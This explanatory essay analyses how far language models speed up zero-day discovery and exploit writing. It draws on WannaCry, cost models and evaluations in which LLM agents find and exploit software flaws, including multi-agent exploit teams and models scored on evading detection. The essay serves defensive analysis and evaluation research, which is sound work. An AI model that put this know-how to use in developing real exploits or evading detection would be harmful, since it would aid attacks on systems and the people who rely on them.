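# How far language models speed up zero-day discovery and exploit development in cyberattacks

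## The stages of an attack and the place of zero-days in it

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into, spy on, damage or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. Some attackers talk a person into giving up a password. Others send data that makes the system's software do something its makers never intended. Attacks of the second kind have long depended on rare skill, because someone has to find a flaw in the software and then work out, often over months, how to use it to take control of a machine. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of that work by reading source code, running programs, looking at what went wrong and trying again. How much this helps an attacker depends on which part of the work they speed up.

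### Flaws, crashes and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its security rules forbid. Most bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities. Two useful categories of vulnerability are memory-safety flaws and logic flaws.

Memory-safety flaws arise when a program mishandles the computer's memory. For example, a program might set aside room for a 64-character name and copy in whatever arrives without checking the length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction to run, whoever supplied the name can choose which instruction the program runs next.

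A logic flaw is a mistake in the rules programmers wrote into a program, which runs as written and doesn't corrupt memory. For example, a web shop might check that a visitor has logged in but not that invoice 1042 belongs to that visitor, so any customer who types that number into the address bar can read the invoice. The difference between logic flaws and overflows matters a lot for automated searching, because an overflow tends to crash the program, which software can easily detect, while the shop displays the wrong invoice without crashing.

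A proof of vulnerability is an input that triggers a flaw, for instance by crashing the program, without giving anyone control. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw for a concrete gain, such as running the attacker's own code. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's maker Anthropic, makes the same distinction but uses the common term "proof of concept" for the crash. Getting from a proof to an exploit can take a lot of work with memory-safety flaws, but with some logic flaws the same input does both, as when someone types 1042 into the address bar.

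A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so no patch exists. People also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw. Once the flaw becomes public, usually along with a patch, it is called an n-day, where n is the number of days since. A machine without the patch still has the same flaw and is arguably at greater risk than before, since attackers can now study the patch to locate the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation.

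### Four stages, seven phases, fifteen tactics

An attack through a software flaw has four stages. In vulnerability identification, someone finds a flaw and, ideally, an input that triggers it. In exploit writing, the same person or someone else builds a working exploit from the flaw. In packet delivery, the attacker gets the exploit to a vulnerable program on the target's machine. The exploit travels in packets, the small chunks in which data crosses a network, whether it arrives in an email attachment, a web page or a message sent straight to a server. In host compromise, the attacker turns one successful run of the exploit into control of that machine, the host, by gaining enough permissions, making the access survive a restart, keeping a connection to it open and avoiding detection.

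The best-known older scheme is the "kill chain" from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) borrowed the term from the military and divided an intrusion into seven phases. Intruders research and pick their targets (reconnaissance), pack an exploit together with a remote-access program (weaponization) and send the package (delivery). Their code then runs on the victim's machine (exploitation), they install a backdoor (installation), and the machine connects to a server under their control (command and control). They can then do what they came for, typically stealing data (actions on objectives). Because the intruders must complete every phase, the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

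The seven phases do not correspond exactly to the four stages. Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders, and their weaponization phase assumes the exploit already exists. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit happen earlier, on the attacker's own machines, where a victim's sensors cannot record them. Others who use the scheme add that work to whichever phase they can. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), puts research on published vulnerabilities under reconnaissance. A cost or success rate for "reconnaissance" may therefore include a good deal of vulnerability research or none, depending on the source.

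ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American organisation MITRE started in 2013, is much more detailed. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish tactics (an attacker's goals, such as getting passwords), techniques (how the attacker pursues them, such as copying passwords from a machine's memory) and procedures (the specific way an attacker carried out a technique). Unlike the Lockheed Martin phases, the tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some of them. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

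| Stage | Lockheed Martin phases | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability identification | None of its own | Resource Development |
| Exploit writing | Before or within weaponization | Resource Development |
| Packet delivery | Reconnaissance, delivery | Reconnaissance, Initial Access |
| Host compromise | Exploitation, installation, command and control | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Command and Control |
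| After the first host | Actions on objectives | Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

The borders in the table are approximate. An intruder may well steal passwords in order to take over the first host, for example.

ATT&CK adds most detail to the later part of an attack, with twelve of its fifteen tactics covering what an attacker does after getting in. Exploit writing is one of dozens of sub-techniques under Resource Development, and its description includes the search for new flaws. The same tactic also shows that attackers can pay to skip a stage. It has separate entries for buying, stealing or downloading exploits, for acquiring information about vulnerabilities, and for buying access to a network that someone else has broken into. It now also lists access to language models as a capability attackers can obtain.

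### WannaCry, stage by stage

On 12 May 2017, a program named WannaCry began locking Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The U.S. Department of Justice blamed a North Korean hacking team in its 2018 announcement, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

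That team had not found the flaw, which was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), which describes the eventual patch, an attacker could run code on a file-sharing server by sending it specially crafted messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the flaw for years. Three former NSA operators told the New York Times, in a 2019 story that the NZ Herald carried, that analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing an exploit, which became known as EternalBlue. Their figure does not separate the time spent on each task.

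Work on the exploit continued after that year. Early versions crashed target machines so often that the analysts nicknamed the tool EternalBluescreen, and a crash could alert the person under surveillance. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story from May 2017, reports that a senior supervisor had to approve each target in the early days and that the tool became more stable only after a few years. An exploit that works once in a laboratory can need much more work before a careful attacker is willing to use it.

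The NSA kept the flaw to itself for more than five years. It warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of the agency's Windows tools. Roberts (2017), in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*, reported the alarm among security experts, then added late that night that Microsoft said it had already patched the flaws.

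WannaCry's makers could therefore skip vulnerability identification and most of exploit writing. The Shadow Brokers had published finished exploits. According to the Daily Herald story, if they had published only the flaw, others would have needed time and talent to turn it into a tool. WannaCry's makers added ransomware and code that copied the whole package from one machine to the next.

Victims did not have to open an attachment or do anything else for the program to be delivered. It travelled over the internet and over the broadband network that links the sites of England's National Health Service (NHS), and the National Audit Office found no case of it spreading through the NHS email system. So properly managed firewalls would have protected organisations at this stage, even if they had not patched the flaw.

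In the last stage, WannaCry encrypted the host's files and locked its users out. Before doing so, it tried to contact a particular web domain, and on the evening of 12 May a security researcher used this as a kill switch. After that, WannaCry could still infect machines but no longer locked them. By mid-September, NHS bodies had identified 92 more organisations whose systems had tried to contact the domain, though some may have done so as part of their own security work. In those that were infected, the earlier stages of identification, exploit and delivery had succeeded, but the attackers gained nothing.

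The flaw was an n-day by the time of the outbreak, having been public for 59 days. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install the patch. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, and Microsoft released a patch for those machines only after the attack. Until then, their owners could protect them only by disconnecting them from the network.

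The 59 days between the Windows patch and WannaCry are not a baseline for the speed of exploit writing, because EternalBlue was older than the patch and anyone could download it for the last 28 of those days. Xiao and colleagues cite the interval as an example from the years when attackers took weeks to work back from a patch to an exploit. It actually shows how long WannaCry's makers took to get hold of an exploit, attach their own code and launch, and how many owners had still not patched by then.

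### Getting in without a zero-day, and when to want one

An attacker with a working password needs no exploit. Passwords leak, people reuse them, and brokers sell access to networks that other criminals have already entered. Attackers also use phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Rodriguez and colleagues call phishing "a top initial access vector", and Hutchins and colleagues noted in 2011 that the exploitation phase may target users instead of a software flaw.

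Attackers also keep using old flaws after they have been patched. Two years after Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, security responders told the New York Times that they were seeing the exploit in attacks almost every day, and hundreds of thousands of computers remained unprotected. Days after WannaCry, Microsoft conceded in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that installing updates can be "a formidable practical challenge" for many customers. As long as so many computers stay unpatched, a criminal who does not much care which organisation pays the ransom has little reason to spend a year looking for a new flaw.

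A zero-day is worth its price when cheaper methods would fail or be too easy to detect. The target may train its staff well and install patches within days, but no patch exists yet for a zero-day. The attacker may also want to avoid leaving a suspicious email behind, or to keep access for years. The NSA had similar reasons for using EternalBlue. One former employee described the intelligence the agency collected through it as "unreal", and because it exploited a flaw in Windows, it gave access to a very large number of targets at once.

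But every use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and its value drops quickly once others know. After the Shadow Brokers' first release, in August 2016, US officials judged that the exploits had already lost much of their intelligence value and decided to alert the affected vendors. Rodriguez and colleagues list secrecy among the main difficulties of a zero-day attack, along with finding the flaw, making the exploit reliable across different systems, striking before a patch appears and choosing targets that justify the effort.

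Even a good zero-day changes only one part of an attack. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same intruders over seven months. In December, by blocking the delivery, the defenders discovered a zero-day exploit against which they had no protection. In March the intruders repackaged the same exploit, sent it from new infrastructure, and got past the defences that had worked in December. At least one other defence stopped them that time, and again in June. This is a single campaign, chosen by a company describing its own method, so it is weak evidence of how often zero-days fail. But it shows that an attack with a new exploit can fail when the intruders reuse enough of the rest of the attack for defenders to recognise them.

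### What passes from one stage to the next

Vulnerability identification produces a location in the code, a list of affected versions and, in the best case, an input that triggers the flaw every time. A suspicion that a function is unsafe is a much weaker starting point, because the exploit writer must first find out whether the flaw is real and whether an outsider's data can reach it.

Exploit writing produces code that works against particular versions of the software in a particular setting, and how much work remains depends on that setting. If the code runs with full control of the machine, the attacker has little left to do in the host-compromise stage. Much more remains if it runs inside a sandbox, a walled-off area from which a program cannot touch the rest of the system, and the attacker may have to return to an earlier stage to find another flaw to get out.

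In the delivery stage, the attacker sends the exploit to a vulnerable program they can reach. EternalBlue could not compromise an unpatched server if a firewall blocked the exploit's traffic. Host compromise then gives the attacker control of the machine, which they can use to steal data or to repeat the delivery stage against another machine on the network, as WannaCry did automatically.

Any test of a language model starts at some stage of an attack, and whatever the testers supply at that point is work the model did not do. Xiao and colleagues first gave their models the published patch and asked for a crash, then gave them a working crash and asked for an exploit. A high score on the second task therefore measures how well a model writes exploits when it already has a proof of vulnerability. Their Firefox trials also ran the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, from a command line,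 so the exploits did not have to reach a victim or go unnoticed.

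## Working out which stage limits the attacker

Speeding up one stage of an attack saves at most the time and money that stage used to take. A model that writes exploits in an hour greatly helps an attacker who spends half the year writing them, but hardly helps one who downloads them ready-made, as WannaCry's makers did. A model's effect on attacks therefore depends on its skill at a stage, how much of the whole job that stage makes up, and whether something else would hold the attacker back anyway.

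### Time

For an attacker who completes the stages one after another, the total time is

T = Σ tᵢ/sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time stage i takes without a model, sᵢ is the factor by which the model speeds it up, and Σ means the sum over all stages. The table applies the formula to an attack with invented figures, with times in days.

| What the model does ten times as fast | Finding the flaw | Writing the exploit | Delivery | Host compromise | Total |
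|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 130 |
| Finding the flaw | 9 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 49 |
| Finding the flaw and writing the exploit | 9 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| Host compromise | 90 | 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 116.5 |

A tenfold speed-up of discovery makes this attack about 2.7 times as fast. Speeding up only discovery and exploit writing cannot bring the total below 20 days, because delivery and host compromise still take that long. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

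The first speed-up also moves the bottleneck from finding the flaw to writing the exploit. Finding the flaw takes 69% of the original 130 days but only 18% of the 49 days that remain, so a second tenfold speed-up of discovery would save only eight more days.

Real attackers depart from the formula in two ways that affect how test results should be interpreted. First, they fail and try again. If a stage succeeds one time in four, it takes four attempts on average, so a model that raises the success rate saves time even if it works no faster. Second, a large group can run the stages in parallel, with some people looking for new flaws while others write exploits for those already found. The number of new exploits per month then depends on the stage with the least capacity. Suppose a group can find ten usable flaws a month but turn only two of them into exploits. If discovery became ten times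 faster, the group would find a hundred flaws a month but still produce only two exploits, at least until it moved some of its searchers to exploit writing.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift, meaning the improvement a model brings over what the attacker could already do. Throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks, while capability uplift improves people's skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. The time formula works well for throughput uplift, but it can't be applied to someone who could never have written the exploit without the model, since there is no tᵢ to divide. To measure capability uplift, testers have to compare what less skilled people achieve with and without the model. The same model may bring only throughput uplift to a veteran team but capability uplift to a ransomware gang that had no one who could write exploits.

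### Costs per flaw and costs per target

An attacker pays for finding a flaw and writing the exploit once, however many victims follow. Delivery and host compromise cost something for every target. The average cost per target is therefore

C = F/N + c

where F is the one-off cost, N the number of targets and c the cost of attacking each one. Say that c is $500 and a model cuts F from $100,000 to $1,000 (again, these are invented figures). An attacker with 10 targets used to pay $10,500 for each and now pays $600. For an attacker with 1,000 targets, the cost falls only from $600 to $501.

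Automating the later stages instead favors attackers with many targets. If F stays at $100,000 and c falls by half, to $250, the attacker with 10 targets saves about 2% and the attacker with 1,000 targets saves 42%. Cheaper zero-days therefore mainly help attackers who want a few particular victims, such as spy agencies, while a gang that attacks everyone it can reach gains more from cheaper delivery and host compromise.

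But the attacker partly chooses N, and a lower F may change that choice. An attacker who paid $100,000 for a zero-day has reason to use it sparingly or save it for valuable targets, since each use might expose it. At $1,000, the attacker could afford a new flaw for each victim and would lose little when defenders discovered one. Some victims would also become worth attacking. For example, if the cost of attacking a victim fell from $10,500 to $600, some people would do it to steal $5,000.

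### What the work costs without a model

The time and cost formulas need real figures for human work, which are scarce because people who sell exploits seldom discuss their business. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, draws on the records of one group of professional exploit developers, which it calls BUSBY. The records cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. For 159 of these, Ablon and Bogart could work out how long it took to turn a known flaw into a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

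BUSBY had not recorded how long it took to find the flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals in the trade. One company said its searches took about a month on average and very rarely more than two. Another estimated two to three weeks, but one group had been examining a single product for 18 months.

Ablon and Bogart estimated a labour cost of about $30,000 per exploit, based on a month of searching, 22 days of exploit writing, and a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overheads. Split in proportion to the days spent, that is roughly $17,300 for finding the flaw and $12,700 for writing the exploit. If a model made only discovery ten times cheaper, the total would still be about $14,400, a little less than half the original, because exploit writing was already 42% of the labour.

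The $30,000 is a minimum, because it excludes test equipment and failed searches. Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers delivers about four working exploits a year. At the same salary and overheads, that comes to $52,500 per exploit. Ablon and Bogart also asked what share of crashes and other triggered bugs are useful to an attacker, and the answers ranged from under 1% to 50%. A model that produces thousands of crashes could therefore leave its user to sort through them, unless it can also identify the useful ones.

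Maintenance adds to the cost, because a new version of the software can break an exploit that worked on the old one. RAND estimated elsewhere that keeping at least five weapons working in a cyber-weapons programme called JCW would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if there were exactly five. This is a budget for a programme, while the $30,000 covers a developer's time on a single exploit, but the comparison shows how small a part of a government's spending the original labour can be.

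Exploits also sold for more than the labour cost of developing them. Ablon and Bogart report that governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most of the exploits they bought, and up to $300,000 for some. They attribute these prices mainly to an exploit's value to the buyer and to limited supply. If they are right, models might lower prices by making exploits more plentiful, even where wages were never the main expense.

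All the exploit-writing times come from one group, and the newest are a decade old. The times also vary widely. Two exploits took two years or more because of reliability problems, and one of them kept working in the laboratory but failed in the field. The NSA's analysts spent almost a year finding and first exploiting the flaw behind EternalBlue, whereas Ablon and Bogart's typical figures add up to 52 days. The typical figures are probably too low for a hard target that the attacker can't swap for an easier one.

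### Google DeepMind's framework

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit are still only part of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues set out to learn where the rest of the effort goes, and then to test a model on the expensive parts. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. With the help of other incident databases, they chose seven types of attack to represent the wider threat:

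- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- cross-site scripting, which plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers
- zero-day attacks

The selection of the seven attack types favoured attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. That is a sensible way to choose what to test, but it means the seven types are not a representative sample of cybercrime.

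For the bottleneck analysis, their second step, the team studied detailed break-in records from the security firm Mandiant and asked ten offensive-security experts at Google about thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and WannaCry. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and any other costs. The team converted days into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

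| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Weaponization, in which the attacker prepares the exploit and the program it carries, accounts for the largest share of the cost. If a model made it free, an attack with these average shares would still cost 64% as much as before. Making reconnaissance free as well would reduce that to 45%. The survey therefore gives some reason to expect AI to make preparing an attack much cheaper, but also reason to doubt that better preparation alone makes attacks ten times cheaper.

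The seven phases don't include a separate one for finding flaws, so it is hard to tell how much of the 36% is zero-day work. The WannaCry estimate would depend heavily on whether the experts counted the NSA's work on EternalBlue or only what WannaCry's makers did with it. The averages are also uncertain. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000, and six of the thirteen attacks had only one expert's estimate, which a second expert then commented on.

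In the third step, the team looked for tests that would show whether a model makes a bottleneck easier for attackers to get past. A model can do this by finishing sooner, succeeding more often, requiring less skill from its user or repeating the task against many targets. The team used 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They came from the company Pattern Labs, which had kept them unpublished so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Some challenges required finding and exploiting a flaw, while others required evading detection or working through a simulated network.

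The last step was to combine the results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how far a model could lower the cost of each type of attack. The team mainly reported the shares of challenges solved, along with a chart of the phases where costs might fall. These shares do not measure how many days or dollars an attacker would save, so estimating cost from a model's skill still relies on judgement.

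An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, tested in 2025, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% in operational security (avoiding discovery and hiding who is behind an attack), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got the syntax of a command wrong, or resorted to generic strategies and repeated small variations of a failed attempt. It had only 30 commands per challenge, which left little room to recover from mistakes.

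Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale (throughput uplift), and that models in isolation were "unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities for threat actors". They were assessing the models of early 2025, and today's models are far better at finding and exploiting flaws.

Rodriguez and colleagues' criticism of the choice of tests holds up better. They argued that other researchers had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and had neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system over time). The model's 40% score in operational security supports them on evasion. They suggest that it did better there because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. The model scored only 11% on reconnaissance, and the stronger evidence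 for including that stage is that attackers were already using AI for it.

### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

Even a large fall in cost need not lead to an equally large rise in attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a set of forecasts about AI and the volume of cyberattacks, starts from the question of why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. The limit may be a step that becomes much harder the more often they do it, such as finding another company that is vulnerable to ransomware. The institute calls this a rate-limiting step. Or the limit may be a reaction to the attacks, such as retaliation or arrests, that grows as attacks increase and pushes them back down. The institute calls this a thermostatic effect.

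According to the institute, an advance in AI will significantly increase the number of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, no strong thermostatic effect is at work, and the advance does not help defenders equally.

Denial-of-service attacks illustrate the first condition. In the cruder kind, the attacker floods a network with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. The institute expects little growth in these attacks because attackers may run out of easily hijacked computers and profitable, unprotected targets, and AI does little to relieve either shortage. In a subtler kind, the attacker imitates real visitors, for instance by filling in forms, and must adapt the attack to each website. The institute expects more of these attacks because this work is laborious for people but suits an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools).

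In Google DeepMind's analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues identify bottlenecks by the resources each phase consumes, whereas the institute looks for whatever stops attackers from doing more. A step that uses few resources can still limit the attacker. If a gang can launder only so much money each month, for example, faster exploit writing won't increase its income much, even if laundering is a small item in its budget.

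The institute calls Google DeepMind's work far more comprehensive and detailed than its own, but criticises it for leaving out the balance between attack and defence and "softer" skills such as money laundering. It also faults the team for not predicting which attacks will increase as AI improves. The first two objections are fair, because the experts' estimates hold the defence fixed and stop when the attacker reaches the goal inside the victim's system. The institute does make the predictions it finds missing, but it has much less data to support them than the team had for its work, and it relied on its own judgement of which steps limit attackers. It has published forecasts for only two of the five kinds of attack it selected, denial of service and targeted phishing, and we can learn little about zero-days from either.

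Its first condition is also a little too strict. A group that no longer needs people to search for flaws can move them to the next limiting step, if their skills carry over. So AI that helps with only one of two limiting steps can still increase the number of attacks, though by less than AI that helps with both.

### Testing one stage at a time

Testers can see which stage a model speeds up by giving it the output of the previous stage, measuring how often it succeeds, and then repeating the test without that help. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, using 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. They built a simple agent around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a web browser, a command line and a few other tools. They tested it with and without each flaw's public description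 from CVE, the standard catalogue of published vulnerabilities. Without the description, the agent had to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts when given the descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none even with the descriptions. Two standard vulnerability scanners also succeeded on none, although they couldn't run on several of the flaws.

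Fang and colleagues interpret the drop from 87% to 7% as a sign that finding the vulnerability is extremely hard. In their follow-up, however, GPT-4 identified the right flaw without a description in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. Ten failures therefore came from not identifying the flaw and four from not exploiting it once identified. At the 87% success rate it achieved with descriptions, GPT-4 would have exploited about four of the five. A published description probably helps with both steps, since it can include where the flaw is and what an attacker can do with it. Withholding it therefore probably makes exploitation harder as well as discovery, but five cases are too few to show by how much.

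The agent could also search the web, where it may have found explanations of how to exploit the published flaws. If so, the 87% overstates its skill at writing exploits. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them, so memory of the training data can't account for most of the result.

Fang and colleagues put the cost at $3.52 per attempt. Since 40% of single attempts succeeded, that is $8.80 per exploit, against $25 for a human expert. The human figure assumes half an hour's work at $50 an hour, far less than BUSBY's median of 22 days. Most of the flaws in the test were in web applications, and the expert would start from a description. BUSBY's developers built reliable exploits for operational use, half of them for memory-corruption flaws. The saving Fang and colleagues measured on easier flaws therefore does not carry over to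 harder ones.

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) narrowed the gap by improving the agent without using a better model. They suspected that a single agent struggled when it had to drop one idea and try another, so they split the work among several. A planning agent explored the website, and a manager passed promising pages to specialists, each with tools and documents for one type of flaw, such as SQL injection. Without descriptions of the flaws, the team exploited 42% of 14 web flaws within five attempts, twice the single agent's rate, and 18% in a single attempt, 4.3 times the single agent's rate. When the researchers chose the specialists at random, without the planning structure, the single-attempt rate fell by a factor of 13. A low score at one stage may therefore reflect the software around the model as much as the model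 itself.

The "zero-days" in the title are published flaws that the agents could not look up. *AutoPentest* (2025), a later paper on a similar system, notes this unusual use of the term and cites the team's earlier result of 53% on 15 flaws. The setup resembles a real zero-day search in that the agent starts without knowing the flaw. But Zhu and colleagues included only flaws they could exploit by hand, so every website contained something to find. Someone looking for a real zero-day may spend weeks on a program without finding anything useful.

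The failures are consistent with exploration still being the team's weak point. In two cases the team never found the page or address that contained the flaw, once because the website did not mention it anywhere. The cost per success was $24.40, nearly three times the $8.80 that Fang and colleagues calculated for an agent given descriptions of the flaws. Most of that difference comes from failed attempts, since a single run cost only slightly more. Zhu and colleagues stress that both figures cover only part of an attack. They also gave the agents what was needed to attack each site, such as a user account, which a real intruder might first have to steal or buy.

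## Measuring vulnerability discovery

Before language models, people found software flaws mainly by fuzzing, static analysis and reading code. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers such as AFL keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and alter it further. The OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects. Fuzzing requires little understanding of the program, but it rarely produces an input that meets several unusual conditions at once.

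A static analyser examines code without running it and flags patterns that often cause errors, such as copying data without checking its length. It scans large projects quickly but raises many false alarms. It is also poor at finding complex logic errors and flaws that depend on timing, according to AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. An expert reading the code can catch these, but browsers and operating systems contain millions of lines.

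*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected companies in April 2026, to find security vulnerabilities. The team put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code as an expert would, formed a hypothesis about a possible flaw, ran the program to check, and repeated these steps as needed. It finished with either a report and an input that triggers the flaw, or a statement that it had found nothing.

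The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. The team then pointed each run at a different file, starting with the highest-rated, to keep hundreds of runs from finding the same flaw. Finally, another run of the model read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and interesting, which removed bugs that would affect almost nobody.

Models also work with older tools. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, fuzzers and debuggers for its search. In TechInformed, Sam Pizzey, an engineer at the security company Intruder, describes a system that pairs a model with Joern, a static analyser. Joern scanned 200 popular WordPress plugins using deliberately loose rules, and the model sorted through the suspicious snippets and tried to exploit them. Without human help, the system found a database-injection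 flaw in a plugin with more than 300,000 users.

### Telling real findings from false ones

An oracle is an automatic check that distinguishes real findings from false ones. For memory-safety flaws, the usual oracle is AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program when a developer builds it. It marks the memory around each block of data as off limits and stops the program with a report as soon as an instruction touches that memory. Without these checks, a write one byte past the end of a block might have no visible effect.

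Oracles let testers count findings without examining each one by hand, and they help the model search. If the model predicts an overflow and AddressSanitizer reports nothing, the model can revise its guess and try again. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude works best when it can check its work with another tool.

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025) describes a May 2025 experiment in which he used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had no tools, so it could not run anything to test its suspicions. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* puts the experiment's signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 1 to 50.

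AddressSanitizer can prove that a memory error occurred, but not that an attacker could exploit it. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs Anthropic reported in Firefox with Opus 4.6 were true positives, while Ben Asher and colleagues count 22 vulnerabilities from the same project. These figures are compatible because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had encouraged the team to submit all its crashes, even those that might not matter for security. Counting confirmed bugs instead of vulnerabilities would make the model look about five times as productive.

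Logic flaws are harder to confirm because confirming one requires knowing the program's intended rules, such as who is supposed to see invoice 1042. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it does, and that it found several ways around login checks. But they can't confirm these findings almost perfectly, as they can with memory-safety flaws, which is one reason they concentrate on memory safety. Published results may therefore reveal less about how well models find logic flaws.

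For some logic flaws, testers can check whether a model has found the flaw by looking for its consequence. If an ordinary test account gains an administrator's powers, there is a flaw, whatever the cause. The model must exploit the flaw as well as find it to pass this check, so a low score could come from weakness at either stage.

### From SQLite to the Linux kernel

The first notable finds came from specialised systems. According to Irregular, Google's Big Sleep agent found its first real-world flaw in autumn 2024, a memory error in the database software SQLite that existing fuzzers had missed. About a year later, Big Sleep's public list contained more than 70 flaws. The US defence research agency DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws by themselves. In the last round, the finalists detected 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up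 from 37% a year earlier.

Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, found three zero-days by accident in 2025. It had added more realistic software to its tests, and the models reported flaws that nobody had planted. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. The programs' maintainers have fixed all three.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that a person checked each one. In the Firefox project that followed, Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after twenty minutes, and by the time the team had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. The two-week search found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of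 the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

AISLE's system found all 12 vulnerabilities that maintainers fixed in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Some were in code from the 1990s. One was of high severity, one moderate and ten low. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) describes the moderate one as a missing check that can cause a memory overflow when a program reads a certain kind of file. The maintainers praised the quality of AISLE's reports.

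"Twelve out of twelve" counts only flaws that people reported and OpenSSL fixed in that release. The number still hidden in the code is unknown. In April, OpenSSL fixed seven more. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE's system found five of them. Unless all seven were in new code, the earlier search had missed at least one.

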